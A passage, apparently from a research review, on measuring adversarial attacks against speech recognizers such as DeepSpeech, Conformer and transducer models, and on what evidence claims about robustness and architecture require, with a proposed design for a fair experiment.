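Markert and colleagues used the same version of DeepSpeech and the same attack settings for English and German, so the recognizer's design can't explain the differences they found. They created 40 attacks per language for each of four types of target. Three types differed in length, and the fourth added a negation.

With the Carlini-Wagner attack, the German model produced the target after significantly fewer steps for all four types, and the noise was significantly quieter for all but the added negation. The German model was trained on about 162 hours of speech, compared with 1,000 for the English one, and was less accurate, but Markert and colleagues think the error rates alone can't explain the result. They suggest that the closer match between spelling and pronunciation in German may also matter.

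Adding the masking stage from the attack on Lingvo mostly removed the advantage. Only four of the 16 comparisons were then significant, and English was the easier language in three of them. The results also depended on the statistical test. For targets of similar length, the number of steps to the best result differed significantly under Welch's t-test (p = 0.0096) but not under the Kruskal-Wallis test (p = 0.28), which compares ranks instead of means.

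If two versions of one architecture can differ this much, a similar difference between two architectures with different training data may have nothing to do with their design. Comparing their error rates on clean speech is not enough to rule this out.

### What each claim requires

Four claims are easy to confuse when reading these results, and each needs different evidence.

One example is enough to show that an adversarial input exists, provided that the real decoder outputs the target and the noise stays within the stated limit. Showing that no such input exists requires a mathematical proof, because failed attacks can't rule one out, however many there are. Carlini and colleagues note that such proofs generally cover only the specific inputs tested.

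To show how often a particular attack finds a working adversarial input, researchers need to report a success rate, a confidence interval and the full attack settings. These results can support a claim such as "5,000 steps of this attack worked on 66 of 100 recordings", but not "a third of recordings are safe".

A claim about how difficult an attack is also requires the noise level, the number of steps and the amount of tuning. The noise level at which an attack succeeds is only an upper limit on the minimum needed. Carlini and Wagner lowered their average noise level by 7 dB on the same model just by adding a second stage with a better loss. If an attack succeeds at −31 dB on one model and −25 dB on another, the second model's true minimum could still be lower, because nobody knows how far each result is from the minimum.

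To show that architecture caused a difference, researchers have to change only the architecture. The difference should also appear in several trained models of each design and under more than one strong attack. Fang, Li and colleagues (2025) come close to such a test for transducers in *Selective Masking Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, where they computed noise for each recording. This attack was easier than forcing a new sentence, because two voices spoke at once and the noise only had to make the recognizer transcribe one of them.

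The attack used 500 steps and succeeded in all 90 trials on each of four models. The average SNR was 37.2 dB for a Conformer with a CTC output and 32.7 dB for a Conformer transducer, so the CTC model was easier to attack by 4.5 dB. The order was reversed for the two models with convolutional encoders, with 28.3 dB for Citrinet, a CTC model, and 29.9 dB for ContextNet, a transducer. The two CTC models differed by almost 9 dB, about twice as much as the two Conformers. Trials on the Conformer CTC model alone ranged from 22.9 to 48.5 dB.

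### A fair comparison of the four designs

A fair experiment would give a CTC model, an attention encoder-decoder, a transducer and a hybrid system the same front end, encoder design and training data. The first three would also use the same word pieces. The hybrid system needs Markov states and a word graph, so it can't match the others completely. It could first run with a graph that gives every word the same weight, and then all four systems could run with the same language model.

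The experiment should have two versions. In the first, all four outputs would share one encoder with fixed weights, so any difference must come from the outputs. In the second, each design would train its own encoder. A gap that appeared only in the second version would suggest that the training loss makes some encoders easier to attack.

To compare architectures directly, a study would test every model on the same recordings and targets, with noise covering the whole recording. The targets should vary in length, include ordinary sentences, rare words and nonsense, and use only words in the hybrid system's lexicon.

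Researchers would tune the attack for each design on separate recordings, using the same number of trial runs. Tuning should include known improvements, such as extra weight on the first token for attention models and updated state alignments for hybrid systems. Each attack should run until doubling the number of steps barely changes the noise level, for example by less than 0.5 dB. Researchers would assess the computation each attack needs separately, by comparing results at equal numbers of steps and at equal computing time.

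For each recording, the researchers would keep the quietest noise that worked across all settings tried and measure its SNR and relative peak level. They could also estimate how natural the altered speech sounds, as Liao and colleagues do with three automatic quality measures. The main result would be a curve for each design showing the share of attacks that succeed at each noise level. Carlini and colleagues recommend extending such curves until every attack succeeds.

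These curves avoid a problem with average noise levels. Suppose attacks on one model all succeed at 30 dB, while attacks on another succeed at 35 dB but on only 66 of 100 recordings. Averaging only the successes makes the second model look more vulnerable, although the attack failed on 34 recordings. The curves would show both facts, and if they crossed, neither model would be more robust at every noise level.

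The number of trained models may matter more than the number of recordings. If the average noise level varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 dB, the difference between two designs would have a margin of error of about 4.4 dB with five models of each design, however many recordings the researchers used. With 20 models of each design, the margin would still be about 1.9 dB.
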